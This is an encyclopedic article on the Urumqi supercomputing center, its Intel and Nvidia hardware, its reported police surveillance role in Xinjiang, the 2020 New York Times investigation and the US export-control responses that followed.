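# Intel and Nvidia chips in the Urumqi police supercomputing center

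## The Urumqi center and the first US restrictions, 2015–2019

The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, also called the Xinjiang Supercomputing Center, is a computing complex in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang in the far west of China. The Chinese computer maker Sugon built it from 2015 on, and its fastest machines ran on chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia. In November 2020, Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in The New York Times that the center processed surveillance data for the police while the authorities in Xinjiang were detaining Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities on a mass scale. Their article, which Low (2020) reposted as *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology*, raised the question of how far American companies and officials should be held responsible for where such chips end up.

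### Detention and predictive policing in Xinjiang

Tension between the Chinese state and Xinjiang's indigenous peoples (mainly Uyghurs, but also Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and others) goes back decades. Millward and Peterson (2020), in *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, trace the present campaign to May 2014, when the region's Communist Party secretary, Zhang Chunxian, launched a "People's War on Terror". Uyghur attackers had struck civilians in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi over the preceding months. The Chinese government describes its measures since then as counterterrorism. Millward and Peterson doubt that its leaders believe this, because the authorities have also locked up secular intellectuals and Uyghur members of the party.

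Policing and detention expanded under Zhang's successor, Chen Quanguo, who arrived from Tibet in August 2016. In a year, he hired 100,000 security personnel and built thousands of small police stations. From the spring of 2017, the authorities detained between 5 and 15 percent of the Muslim population, according to Millward and Peterson, and held more than a million people in internment camps without trial. Prosecutors also charged more than 350,000 people in the ordinary courts over 2017 and 2018, up from fewer than 30,000 a year.

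Police relied partly on computers to choose whom to detain at that scale. Predictive policing means using data to pick out people for police attention before any crime, and in Xinjiang that attention often meant detention. Drawing on Uyghur testimony and official policy documents, Mozur and Clark reported that the signs that could count against a person included showing Muslim piety, having relatives abroad, and owning two phones or none. The main tool was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, a system meant to take in everything the police collected, from face scans and DNA to bank records and the contents of phones. Its algorithms estimated how likely each person was to be an "extremist", a word left undefined in the leaked documents about the system.

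Those documents give figures for one week in June 2017, when the IJOP flagged 24,421 people as suspicious in four prefectures and districts. The police arrested 706 of them as criminals, put 2,096 under "preventive surveillance" and sent 15,683 to the camps. Nearly two thirds of the people flagged went to a camp, about 22 for each one arrested. A subsidiary of the state defense conglomerate CETC, not Sugon, built the IJOP, so these figures are evidence of what could happen to people in Xinjiang after a computer flagged them, but not of what the machines in Urumqi did.

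Demand for more computing came from the party's leadership. Meng Jianzhu, then the party's senior official for the police and courts, toured Xinjiang in late August 2017 and called for using big data and artificial intelligence to fight terrorism there, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State* (2017).

### Sugon and its center

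Sugon, formally Dawning Information Industry, is a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Academy researchers who had built supercomputers under a state technology program founded the company in 1996 to sell the machines. By April 2018, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2018), or China Electronics News, Sugon had held the largest share of China's hundred fastest computers for eight years running and had built more than 40 "city cloud" centers, more than any other Chinese company. In a city cloud, government offices and businesses share one data center instead of each buying servers.

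Most of Sugon's buyers look ordinary. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (孙, 袁 and colleagues, 2018), China's ranking of its hundred fastest computers, lists Sugon machines at the national weather service, the internet companies ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com, and the State Grid electricity company. It also lists four at unnamed "information centers", with "security" as the field of use. An American exporter selling chips to Sugon could not tell from the order alone which of these customers would get them.

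The Urumqi project began as a cloud computing center for the city. Sugon and the city's high-tech zone laid the foundation stone on October 20, 2015. Yang (2015), in *Urumqi breaks ground on new cloud computing center*, put the first phase at 8,000 square meters and 250 million yuan (about $39 million), with Sugon as the investor. The planned services were e-government, e-commerce, culture and "social management", all in several languages. Chinese officials use "social management" broadly, to include public order, so the list could include policing without naming it. Qiu (2016), in *Urumqi to initiate its Cloud Computing Center*, reported that by June 2016 the investment had reached one billion yuan (roughly $150 million) and that the stated aim was to make Urumqi an "intelligent city". Mozur and Clark found that Sugon and state media also advertised the center's ties to the police from 2015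 on.

The center's opening date is uncertain. Qiu expected service to start in August 2016, and Mozur and Clark give 2016 as the opening year. But China Daily's *Urumqi Cloud Computing Center nears completion* (2017) gives May 2017 as the planned start of operations. Part of the complex may have been running before the rest was finished, but none of the three accounts makes this clear. By 2017, the plan was for 2,000 rack cabinets with room for more than 50,000 servers, and a staff of just over 20.

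The Urumqi center's name is also easy to confuse with that of the "Xinjiang Cloud Computing Center", which appears to be a separate operation. A Sugon joint venture has run the cloud center under a government license since January 2014, almost two years before the Urumqi foundation stone was laid. The cloud center has its own page at the Xinjiang Technical Institute of Physics and Chemistry.

### The two ranked machines

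A camera feed is a stream of still pictures, often 25 a second. To find a face or license plate in a picture, a program runs it through a neural network, which mainly involves multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other's results, so they can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a dozen or so powerful cores, suited to running varied instructions in sequence. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different numbers at once. Servers for video analysis usually have both. The processor manages the feeds and the data, and the GPUs do the heavy arithmetic.

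Two such machines put the center in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers. The ranking is based on how fast each computer solves a huge system of linear equations. Speed is measured in petaflops, and one petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The specifications below, except for the GPU counts, come from the center's TOP500 page, *Xinjiang SC Center*.

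| | 2018 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor | Xeon E5-2680v4, 14 cores | Xeon Gold 5118, 12 cores |
| Nvidia GPU | Tesla P100 | Tesla V100 |
| Cores, as TOP500 counts them | 30,240 | 44,720 |
| Measured speed | 1.42 petaflops | 2.12 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak | 2.41 petaflops | 3.90 petaflops |
| First ranking | No. 221, November 2018 | No. 135, November 2019 |
| Number of GPUs | 480, from the maker | about 520, an estimate |

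The center fell to no. 290 on the TOP500 list in June 2019, as faster machines elsewhere joined the list, then rose to no. 135 in November, its highest ranking. TOP500 counted one system at the center in June and two in November, so the V100s arrived as a second machine and the P100 machine remained. Mozur and Clark wrote that new chips had pushed the center's computer up the ranking, which suggests an upgrade to the existing machine.

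TOP500 does not publish the number of GPUs, but it can be calculated from the core counts. For these machines, the total counts each of a GPU's "multiprocessors", the blocks into which Nvidia groups the arithmetic units, as one core. A P100 has 56 of them and a V100 has 80. For the 2018 machine, 孙 and colleagues printed the parts list that Sugon had supplied, which shows 240 Xeons and 480 P100s. The cores in those chips add up exactly to the TOP500 total.

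240 × 14 + 480 × 56 = 3,360 + 26,880 = 30,240

With two processors to a server, the usual arrangement, that makes 120 servers with four GPUs each.

The number of GPUs in the 2019 machine can only be estimated, because there is no parts list. The estimate assumes that Sugon kept the same ratio of two GPUs to each processor. Three other Sugon machines with V100s, which 孙 and colleagues list at JD.com and two cloud companies, have that ratio, and their core totals also fit a count of 80 per V100. At that ratio, each Xeon Gold 5118 and its two GPUs account for 172 cores, 12 in the processor and 160 in the GPUs. Dividing the machine's 44,720 cores by 172 gives exactly 260 processors, so it would have 520 V100s in 130 servers.

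The whole number supports this arrangement but doesn't settle it, since 430 servers with two processors and one V100 each would also add up to 44,720 cores. The peak speed is a second check. The plug-in card version of the V100 performs about 7.07 trillion operations a second at the precision TOP500 uses, so 520 of them reach 3.67 petaflops. The 260 Xeons add 0.23, assuming 32 operations per core per clock cycle, for a total of 3.90, the listed figure. At the same rates, 430 V100s and 860 Xeons give 3.80. In the Chinese ranking, the figure for this Xeon model is only half as many operations per cycle. That puts the arrangement with 520 V100s 3 percent below the listed peak and the one with 430 about 12 percent below, so 520 fits better either way. The same check on the 2018 machine, with 480 P100s at 4.76 trillion operations each, gives its listed 2.41 petaflops.

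Together the ranked machines held roughly 1,000 Nvidia GPUs, which supplied nearly all of their computing power, including about 95 percent of the 2018 machine's peak. However, TOP500 rank is a poor guide to how well the center could analyze video. The TOP500 test uses the high-precision arithmetic that weather models need, while image recognition can use much lower precision. The V100 has special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which the test doesn't use. The second machine was therefore probably a larger improvement for surveillance than the 49 percent rise in measured speed suggests.

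These machines also cannot be assumed to be the whole center. Sugon had planned room for 50,000 servers, and these roughly 250 are half a percent of that. TOP500 includes only systems that someone chooses to report. Mozur and Clark wrote that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the complex since it opened, but the two TOP500 entries begin in 2018 and do not show what was running before then.

The hardware does not show police use either. The Sugon computer at JD.com, an online retailer, had the same 240 Xeons and the same number of GPUs as the 2018 machine in Urumqi. JD.com's GPUs were the newer V100s, and its network was slower. The Chinese ranking lists the Urumqi machine's field of use only as "supercomputing center".

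### The Entity List and the two listings of 2019

The United States can restrict exports based on what a product can do, how the buyer will use it, or who the buyer is. The Entity List restricts exports by buyer. It is published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organizations to list. To add one, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

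Exporters can still supply a listed organization, but they must first get a license for any item that falls under the US export regulations. BIS states in advance how it will treat applications, and a "presumption of denial" means that it will normally refuse them. The license requirement applies to new shipments, not equipment already in place, and some chips that American companies make abroad fall outside the regulations.

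The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sugon to the Entity List on June 24, 2019, with a license requirement for all items and a presumption of denial. It also added three chip companies tied to Sugon. BIS gave its reasons in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). It named Sugon as one of three organizations leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion operations per second, and said Sugon had publicly acknowledged "a variety of military end uses and end users" for its machines. The other two organizations were an institute that belongs to the Chinese army and the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers that BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

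The notice does not mention Xinjiang, the police or surveillance. Sugon's entry lists nine aliases and three addresses, all in Beijing or Tianjin, and does not include the Urumqi center. The center would have been an odd target for a rule about exascale computing, since an exascale machine is more than 400 times as fast as the faster of the two machines in Urumqi. The published grounds for listing Sugon were military, although later accounts often give abuses in Xinjiang as the reason. Officials may have had Xinjiang in mind as well.

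On October 9, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* added 28 organizations that BIS held to be implicated in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it, including Urumqi's, and the police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the image-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. In *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, the law firm Baker McKenzie said it believed this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items under US export rules.

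Sugon is not one of the 28. Its absence is weak evidence about what officials knew of the Urumqi center, because by October Sugon already needed a license for everything, on slightly stricter terms than the new names. BIS promised the police bodies and the eight companies case-by-case review for a few categories, such as protective gear against chemical and biological agents, but it made no exceptions for Sugon. BIS could have put human rights on record as a reason by adding it to Sugon's entry, but it did not do so in this notice.

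The V100 machine entered the TOP500 in November 2019, five months after Sugon's listing. The chips may still have been sold legally. TOP500 gives only the system's year, and Sugon could have received them well before June. The old rules also still applied to goods that were on their way to a port on June 24 under an actual order. Mozur and Clark reported that the sales predated the restrictions and found no evidence that they broke any law. The listing did not affect chips already in Urumqi, and TOP500 still ranked both machines in November 2020, the month the Times article appeared.

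## What The New York Times reported in November 2020, and how the companies answered

Mozur and Clark's article came out on November 22, 2020, under the headline *China's Surveillance State Sucks Up Data. U.S. Tech Is Key to Sorting It*. TOP500 had already publicly listed the center and its American chips. The two reporters added the connection to the police, which they pieced together mostly from public statements that Chinese officials, Sugon and Nvidia had made over the previous five years. They did not get inside the center, and they cited no internal police records about it.

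### The evidence for police use

In August 2017, local officials said that the center would support Sharp Eyes, a national program to connect public and private security cameras to a police network. This is the article's clearest official statement of police use, though it describes only a plan. The officials also described searching 100 million photos in a second. Mozur and Clark appear to attribute that speed to the center itself, but Eponymous Pickle's *Need the Right Data, Methods and the Willingness to use them* (2020), a blog post with an abstract of the article, attributes it to the police project.

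The number is believable, and reaching it doesn't take a supercomputer. Face-search software converts each photo into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and stores it. To look for someone, the software converts a new picture the same way and measures how close the result is to each stored list. Each comparison takes about one multiplication and one addition per number, or roughly 1,000 operations per stored photo.

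100 million × 1,024 ≈ 0.1 trillion operations

A single P100 does 4.76 trillion operations a second even at the high precision that TOP500 uses. Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The lists fill about 205 gigabytes at four bytes a number, so holding them would take 13 of the 2018 machine's 480 P100s, at 16 gigabytes each. A hundred million photos is about four for every resident of Xinjiang, far more than a small watch list would contain.

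The heavier computation comes earlier, when a neural network has to find the faces and license plates in live video. Jack Poulson, a former Google engineer who founded the advocacy group Tech Inquiry, told the Times that this step is a surveillance state's main limit, because it has more footage than people can watch and needs machine learning to pick out the events of interest. By 2018, according to Sugon's disclosures, the center's computers could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyze 1,000 of them at once. Those figures support Mozur and Clark's statement that the machines could process more footage in a day than one person could watch in a year.

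1,000 feeds × 24 hours = 24,000 hours of footage in a day

365 days × 24 hours = 8,760 hours in a year

The center could therefore process about 2.7 years of footage a day. A person watching eight hours every day would need more than eight years to see it all. But any system that can follow 366 cameras can process more than a year of footage a day, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. If the 2018 machine did the work, each of its GPUs would have had only about two feeds to handle. That seems a light load for such a chip. The machine may have been used mostly for other work, the network or software may have been the limit, or Sugon may have meant different servers in the same complex. The figure of 1,000 feeds is a capacity and doesn't show how many cameras the police actually connected.

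In a 2018 article on one of its social media accounts, Sugon said that its software could combine police data from video, Wi-Fi hot spots, checkpoints and face recognition for different police departments. When local Communist Party leaders visited the center that year, Sugon wrote on its website that the computers had changed the approach from tracking people after the fact to "predictive policing." Sugon was praising its own product for an official visit, and companies often exaggerate what their systems do on such occasions.

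The kinds of data Sugon listed overlap with those that fed the IJOP, the region's main police data platform. Mozur and Clark did not report that the center ran the IJOP or exchanged data with it, and no one they interviewed traced a detention to a match made by the center's machines. Showing that Nvidia's chips in Urumqi led to a particular person's detention in a camp would require evidence of both links, or at least records from the police who made the arrest.

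It is also unclear how much of the center's work was for the police. In April 2017, four months before the officials' statement about Sharp Eyes, Ji Zhe, a staff member, described the center to China Daily as a cheaper way for government offices to put their services online. Ji also mentioned a multilingual platform for information searches and education, but not the police. Both descriptions could be true, since a city cloud has many users, but a foreigner who followed the project only in English might have learned only about its civilian uses.

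The center's location is weaker evidence than the statements. Two data centers run by the security forces stood next door, and there were six prisons and re-education centers nearby. Experts told the Times that having the police data centers so close could reduce lag, but the reduction would be small. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a police data center 20 kilometers away would add only a tenth of a millisecond each way. Short, very high-capacity cables, cheap land and a shared power supply are better reasons to build side by side. When a Times reporter tried to visit in 2019, plainclothes police officers followed him and a guard turned him away. But police followed foreign reporters in many parts of Xinjiang, so their presence is weak evidence about this particular building.

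Nvidia had distributed marketing material in China, about five years old by the time of the article, that promoted the Urumqi complex and said a "high capacity video surveillance application" there had satisfied the customer. If that is right, Nvidia knew of a surveillance use and presented it as a success. The date is puzzling, because five years before the article, in late 2015, Sugon had only just laid the foundation stone. The material may be a little newer, or it may describe an earlier Sugon installation, perhaps the separate and older Xinjiang Cloud Computing Center. It almost certainly does not describe the two ranked machines, because Nvidia did not release their chips, the P100 and V100, until 2016 and 2017.

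### What Nvidia, Intel and Sugon said

Both American companies said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology. Nvidia said that its marketing material referred to older products and that video surveillance had been a normal part of the discussion of "smart cities", the Chinese effort to use technology to deal with traffic, pollution and crime. A spokesman said the company had no reason to expect its products to be used "for any improper purpose". He also said that since the 2019 restrictions, Sugon had not been a significant customer and Nvidia had given it no technical help.

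This is a fair enough account of 2015. But the mass detentions began in the spring of 2017, and Nvidia openly pursued the surveillance market. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the video surveillance publication IPVM, quotes a since-deleted September 2017 post on Nvidia's blog in which the company said that its Tesla P4 GPUs made a Huawei video product 22 times as fast.

The answer is less convincing for the V100s. Sugon probably bought them in 2018 or the first half of 2019, after the camps had become world news and Sugon had advertised predictive policing at the center. Nvidia may well not have known where those GPUs were going, because Sugon had many ordinary customers. But Nvidia had once promoted video surveillance at a Sugon site in Urumqi, so it had a reason to ask.

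Other documents suggest that suppliers could have found out how police planned to use their chips. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs summarized another IPVM investigation in *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. According to that summary, procurement documents for at least eight Chinese police projects called for Intel and Nvidia chips to run software that picks out Uyghur faces. Intel told IPVM that it had not known about this, condemned it, and said that it did not always control where its chips went. Nvidia did not reply.

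In December 2020, IPVM described a January 2018 Huawei test report in which Megvii's face-recognition software passed a check for a "Uyghur alert" on a system with Nvidia P4s. Huawei answered that this was only a test and that no one had used the software in the real world. IPVM noted that the chips were freely available and that it was unknown whether Nvidia knew of this use. None of this concerns the Urumqi center, but it makes it harder to believe that the chipmakers were unaware of the market in general than that they were unaware of a single shipment. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Associated Press reported in 2025 that several American companies had knowingly sold to Chinese police or surveillance firms.

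Intel told the Times that it no longer sold chips for supercomputers to Sugon, although it still sold the company lower-end chips. It's hard to tell how much of this was Intel's choice, because Sugon had been on the Entity List since June 2019. The chips Intel kept selling were presumably either licensed or not covered by the export regulations. Mozur and Clark did not say which, but they found no evidence of illegal sales by Intel or Nvidia.

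Intel also said that it would restrict or end business with any customer it found had used its products to violate human rights. In December, Nextgov's *Intel, Nvidia Face Questions from Lawmakers on Sale of Supercomputing Chips* (2020) quoted a stricter promise from a spokesperson, who said that once Intel became aware of "a concern" about a business partner, it would restrict or cease business until it had "high confidence" that its products were not being used for abuses. Under that wording, Intel would act on a concern without waiting for proof, and a front-page investigation of one of its customers would seem to raise one. Intel did not say whether it had opened a review of Sugon or what it had concluded about the center.

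The promise is still company policy. Intel (2009) repeats it almost word for word in its human rights principles, last updated in February 2026, after warning that it does not always know and cannot control what its customers build. There were also some signs of unease inside Intel. Three people familiar with the matter told the Times that in 2019 one business unit had drafted ethics guidelines for the uses of its AI technology. Intel had not made the guidelines public.

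Jason Matheny, a former US intelligence official and the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought a lack of control over customers was no longer a good enough answer. He wanted both government and industry to be "more thoughtful", now that a single supercomputer could potentially watch millions of people in real time. Georgetown's center posted a quotation from the interview on its site. Based on Sugon's figure of 1,000 feeds, the Urumqi center could watch millions of people only in a loose sense. A busy street camera may see thousands of different people in a day, so 1,000 cameras could record millions of sightings, but they could not keep each person in view.

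Sugon said that the complex was originally meant to track license plates and do other smart-city work, but that the systems had proved ineffective and it had switched them to other uses. It did not say when it made the change or what the new uses were. Two years earlier, Sugon had praised the same systems for predictive policing, and as recently as September 2020, Chinese state media still described the center as a place for processing video and images to manage cities.

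There is some reason to believe Sugon's claim that the results were poor. Human Rights Watch (2022) warned against overstating what Chinese police technology can do, because the police often struggle to combine data held in separate systems. Combining such data was what Sugon had offered them. But Sugon was under American sanctions when it replied to the Times, and it had an obvious interest in making the surveillance sound finished. It had the least reason to invent its confirmation that surveillance was among the center's original purposes, which makes it very hard to argue that the center's history was purely civilian. It is much less certain whether the surveillance was still going on in November 2020.

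### Ordinary chips in police hands

Mozur and Clark also found procurement documents for police purchases elsewhere in Xinjiang. In 2019, the police in two counties, Yanqi and Qitai, bought surveillance systems that ran on lower-end Intel chips. In April 2020, the public security bureau of Kizilsu, a Kyrgyz autonomous prefecture in the far west of the region, bought a computing platform whose servers also used lower-end Intel chips. The US government had put that bureau on the Entity List six months earlier.

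In one way these purchases are better evidence than anything about the Urumqi center, because the police themselves were the buyers and the users don't have to be inferred from a brochure or a map. The documents don't show how the chips got there. A Chinese company could have built the servers from chips it had bought before the listing, or bought the chips from a reseller abroad. Mozur and Clark pointed to resellers in other countries, and to chips that American companies make overseas, as ways around the restrictions. The Kizilsu purchase therefore shows that a listed police force could still get American technology, but not that Intel sold it any or that anyone broke the rules.

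Restricting only the fastest chips may also not stop such sales. The Urumqi center was large, with 1,000 feeds, but much of what local police want from video needs a far smaller system. A county's license-plate system may need only a few ordinary servers, the same kind that schools and hospitals buy.

Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, saw China's dependence on American chips as a way for other countries to push back, but she feared that within a few years China would make its own and there would then be no means of stopping the abuses. The police tenders that IPVM found fit her view that Chinese buyers still needed American chips, since they specified those chips even while the Chinese government was promoting domestic ones. Some people in the technology industry, however, told Mozur and Clark that the bans already went too far, because they cost American companies harmless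 sales and gave China more reason to develop its own chips.

### The letters from Rubio and McGovern

Within two weeks, two members of Congress wrote to Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, about the report. Representative James McGovern, a Democrat, and Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, led the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights in the country. The Office of Rep. Jim McGovern published their letter, dated December 4, as *Letter to Intel CEO re XUAR Surveillance* (2020). The commission's press release of December 8, *Xinjiang* (2020), includes the full text of an almost identical letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

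The lawmakers asked each company whether it knew it was selling to organizations on the Entity List, how many export licenses it had sought and received for them, and how much revenue it had earned from those customers over the past year. They also asked what checks the company had made to keep its products from being used in human rights abuses, and to what extent it knew the products would support China's police, state security ministry and paramilitary force. Nvidia got a sixth question about Arm, the British chip designer it was trying to buy. The lawmakers wrote that senior people at Arm had said publicly that they set up a Chinese joint venture in 2018 partly to sell more to the military and security services.

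The lawmakers' questions were reasonable, and an answer to the one about licenses could have revealed facts that reporters had no way of getting. But the lawmakers did not ask when either company had sold the chips that ended up in Urumqi, how many there were, or whether its engineers had helped set them up. Even full answers might have added little to what Mozur and Clark had already reported about the history of the center's machines.

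The letters also contain several mistakes. Rubio and McGovern called the center "currently" the 135th most powerful supercomputer in the world, but that was its TOP500 ranking in November 2019. It had fallen to no. 177 by June 2020 and no. 210 by that November. They also referred to Nvidia's "recent acquisition" of Arm, although Nextgov reported that regulators had not yet approved the deal and the two companies were still separate.

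Rubio and McGovern wrote that the Commerce Department had listed 48 Chinese organizations since October 2019 for their part in the Xinjiang abuses, and they named Sugon as one of the organizations with such a role. They cited reporting by the Times and others for the claim about Sugon. But the department had listed Sugon before October 2019, and the grounds it published were military. Nextgov then repeated the claim, attributing it to the lawmakers, and a reader could easily conclude that the US government had already found Sugon complicit in the abuses.

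Rubio and McGovern wrote that public information "indicates" that the center "is used" for predictive policing. Their main basis was a boast Sugon made in 2018, but by the time they wrote, Sugon had said that the surveillance systems were no longer in use. They could reasonably have doubted Sugon, but they did not mention its denial. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada was more careful about the companies, and wrote that it was unclear whether they had known what their technology would support.

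Neither Intel nor Nvidia appears to have published a reply to the lawmakers' letters, which set no deadline. Intel confirmed to Nextgov that it had received its letter but would not say whether Swan planned to answer. An Intel spokesman, William Moss, repeated the company's human rights policy to Reuters, whose story the South China Morning Post published as *Intel and Nvidia questioned over sale of tech to China*. Nvidia declined to comment to Nextgov or Reuters. The fullest public response came from Arm, which had not received a letter. Arm told Nextgov that it and its parent, SoftBank, owned 49 percent of the joint venture, that the venture was the only distributor of Arm's designs in China, and that Arm and its subsidiaries had complied with all applicable US export laws.

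## How US export rules changed, 2020–2024

The Times published its report nineteen days after Joe Biden was elected president. Mozur and Clark wrote that his administration would have to decide whether to tighten, loosen or rethink the restrictions it would inherit from the Trump administration.

Some people in the technology industry wanted looser rules, arguing that the bans blocked harmless sales and pushed China to make its own chips. The first complaint is plainly true of Sugon, which had many ordinary customers. The second is harder to judge because China was already spending billions of dollars to develop chips, though American restrictions probably sped up that effort. Critics of the sales worried about workarounds such as foreign resellers, and wanted companies and officials to track more closely where chips went. Both sides could be right, because a badly designed rule could block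 harmless sales and still let the police buy chips.

*China's Surveillance State: A Global Project*, a study from August 2021, supported the critics. Valentin Weber and Vasilis Ververis examined public Chinese bidding documents and concluded that Cisco, Dell, HP, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle still supplied Chinese police departments, according to Radio Free Asia's *US tech products enable Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang, researchers find* (2021). They also thought it "likely" that Intel processors were helping the police monitor Urumqi's airport. The documents are better evidence that American products were still reaching the police than that the manufacturers knew, because a tender can name an Intel chip without Intel knowing who the buyer is, and many of the sales went through subsidiaries or other companies. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, paid for the study. Weber told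 Radio Free Asia that companies were unlikely to change unless the US government imposed consequences at home for such sales.

### Human rights rules

On October 6, 2020, before the Times report came out, BIS extended human rights review to nearly everything that needs an export license in *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020). Until then, officials had weighed human rights mainly for "crime control" goods, such as fingerprint equipment. They had also looked for evidence that the buyer's government might have violated human rights. Under the new rule, they needed only a risk that someone would use the item for abuses, including surveillance and detention, to raise a concern.

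However, this review applies only if a sale needs a license for some other reason. In 2020, an ordinary Chinese company could buy V100s without one, so no official would have examined the sale. Exporters did need a license to supply Sugon, but BIS had already told them in June 2019 that it would normally refuse one. The new policy therefore made little difference to the center.

In March 2023, BIS added the protection of human rights to its criteria for the Entity List, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2023). BIS presented the new wording as confirming a power it already had. It had been listing organizations over abuses in Xinjiang since 2019, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a textile company.

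BIS also listed five companies with addresses in Xinjiang, one of them in Urumqi, for their part in the repression. One of the five, Yutian Haishi Meitian, was majority-owned by the camera maker Hikvision and had its registered address at the local police offices, according to Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance*. BIS had listed Hikvision in 2019, but a listing did not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary.

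By July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed 103 organizations on human rights grounds. But a police force can get around individual listings by buying through a company that BIS has never heard of. That month, BIS (2024) proposed a rule for a whole class of buyers, which it called "foreign-security end users". The term covered police and security services at every level, from national ministries to towns. It also covered other organizations that did police or security work for them, which BIS wrote might include "analytic and data centers".

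Under the proposal, exporters would need a license for anything on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods, if they knew it was meant even partly for such a user in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS would judge applications case by case and normally refuse those with an unacceptable risk of abuses.

Of everything BIS adopted or proposed in these years, this rule fits the Urumqi center best. Analyzing camera feeds for the police is a form of monitoring, and the rule would cover the center even if it also did other work. Chips like the V100 are on the control list too, though under entries that restrict sales to only a few countries, such as Iran. It would have been difficult to show what the exporter knew. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. But Nvidia would still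 have had to know or strongly suspect that a particular Sugon order was going to Urumqi.

BIS also proposed to control facial recognition systems built for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, along with software for matching faces. It excluded systems that unlock phones, cars or offices, and software that only detects that a person is in the picture. These controls would have had little effect on the center, because the known American contribution there was general-purpose chips, not chips designed for face recognition, and Chinese companies such as Megvii and SenseTime had their own matching software.

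Many exporters preferred controls based on the end use or end user to controls on listed products. In 2020, BIS received 22 comments on an inquiry about surveillance technology, and eleven favored this approach. Those commenters argued that the same product often has both harmless and harmful uses, so a list broad enough to stop the harmful ones would also block ordinary trade and soon be out of date.

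Neither part of the 2024 proposal appears to have taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the comment period to October 15, 2024. In December it still planned to issue a final rule, according to the agenda printed in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next agenda, issued by the second Trump administration, did not include the proposal but still listed a companion proposal on foreign military and intelligence users. That agenda appears in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

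*Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, included a crime-control rule among those the Commerce Department had withdrawn. This was probably not the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, because the December agenda had a separate crime-control proposal at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a website that tracks federal rules still had no final version of the 2024 proposal.

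### Limits on computing power

In October 2022, BIS set its first performance thresholds for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These are technical limits above which a chip needs an export license, whatever the buyer wants it for. BIS also pointed to a weakness in older rules that depended on what a seller knew: China's merging of civilian and military research made it harder to tell which products were going to forbidden uses. Sugon's mix of customers creates the same problem.

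BIS gave mostly military reasons, including nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles. But it also wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". That concern raises the question of whether the limits would have covered the machines in Urumqi.

The chip limit is based on a score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The V100 version with fast links to other chips does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

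125 × 16 = 2,000

The score limit is 4,800. The slightly slower plug-in version of the V100, which best fits the Urumqi machine's listed speed, scores about 1,800. The older P100 scores about 300, and the Intel processors in the 2019 machine score less than 60. Under the 2022 rule, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more before it needed a license. The faster V100 reaches about 300. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

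Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a version of the A100 with slower links but the same computing speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added limits on density, meaning the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density limits, a company could have split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a score below 4,800. The V100 is unusually large, at 815 square millimeters, which lowers its density.

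2,000 ÷ 815 ≈ 2.45

The V100's performance density is below 3.2, the level at which a chip with its score needs a license. A 625-square-millimeter chip with the same performance would have reached that level.

| Limit | License needed from | V100 or 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chip score, 2022 | 4,800, with links of 600 gigabytes a second | 2,000, with links of 300 |
| Chip score, 2023 | 4,800 | 2,000 |
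| Density for scores of 1,600 or more, 2023 | 3.2 | 2.45 |
| Density for scores of 2,400 or more, 2023 | 1.6 | Score too low to count |
| Supercomputer, 2022 | 100 petaflops | 3.9 petaflops |

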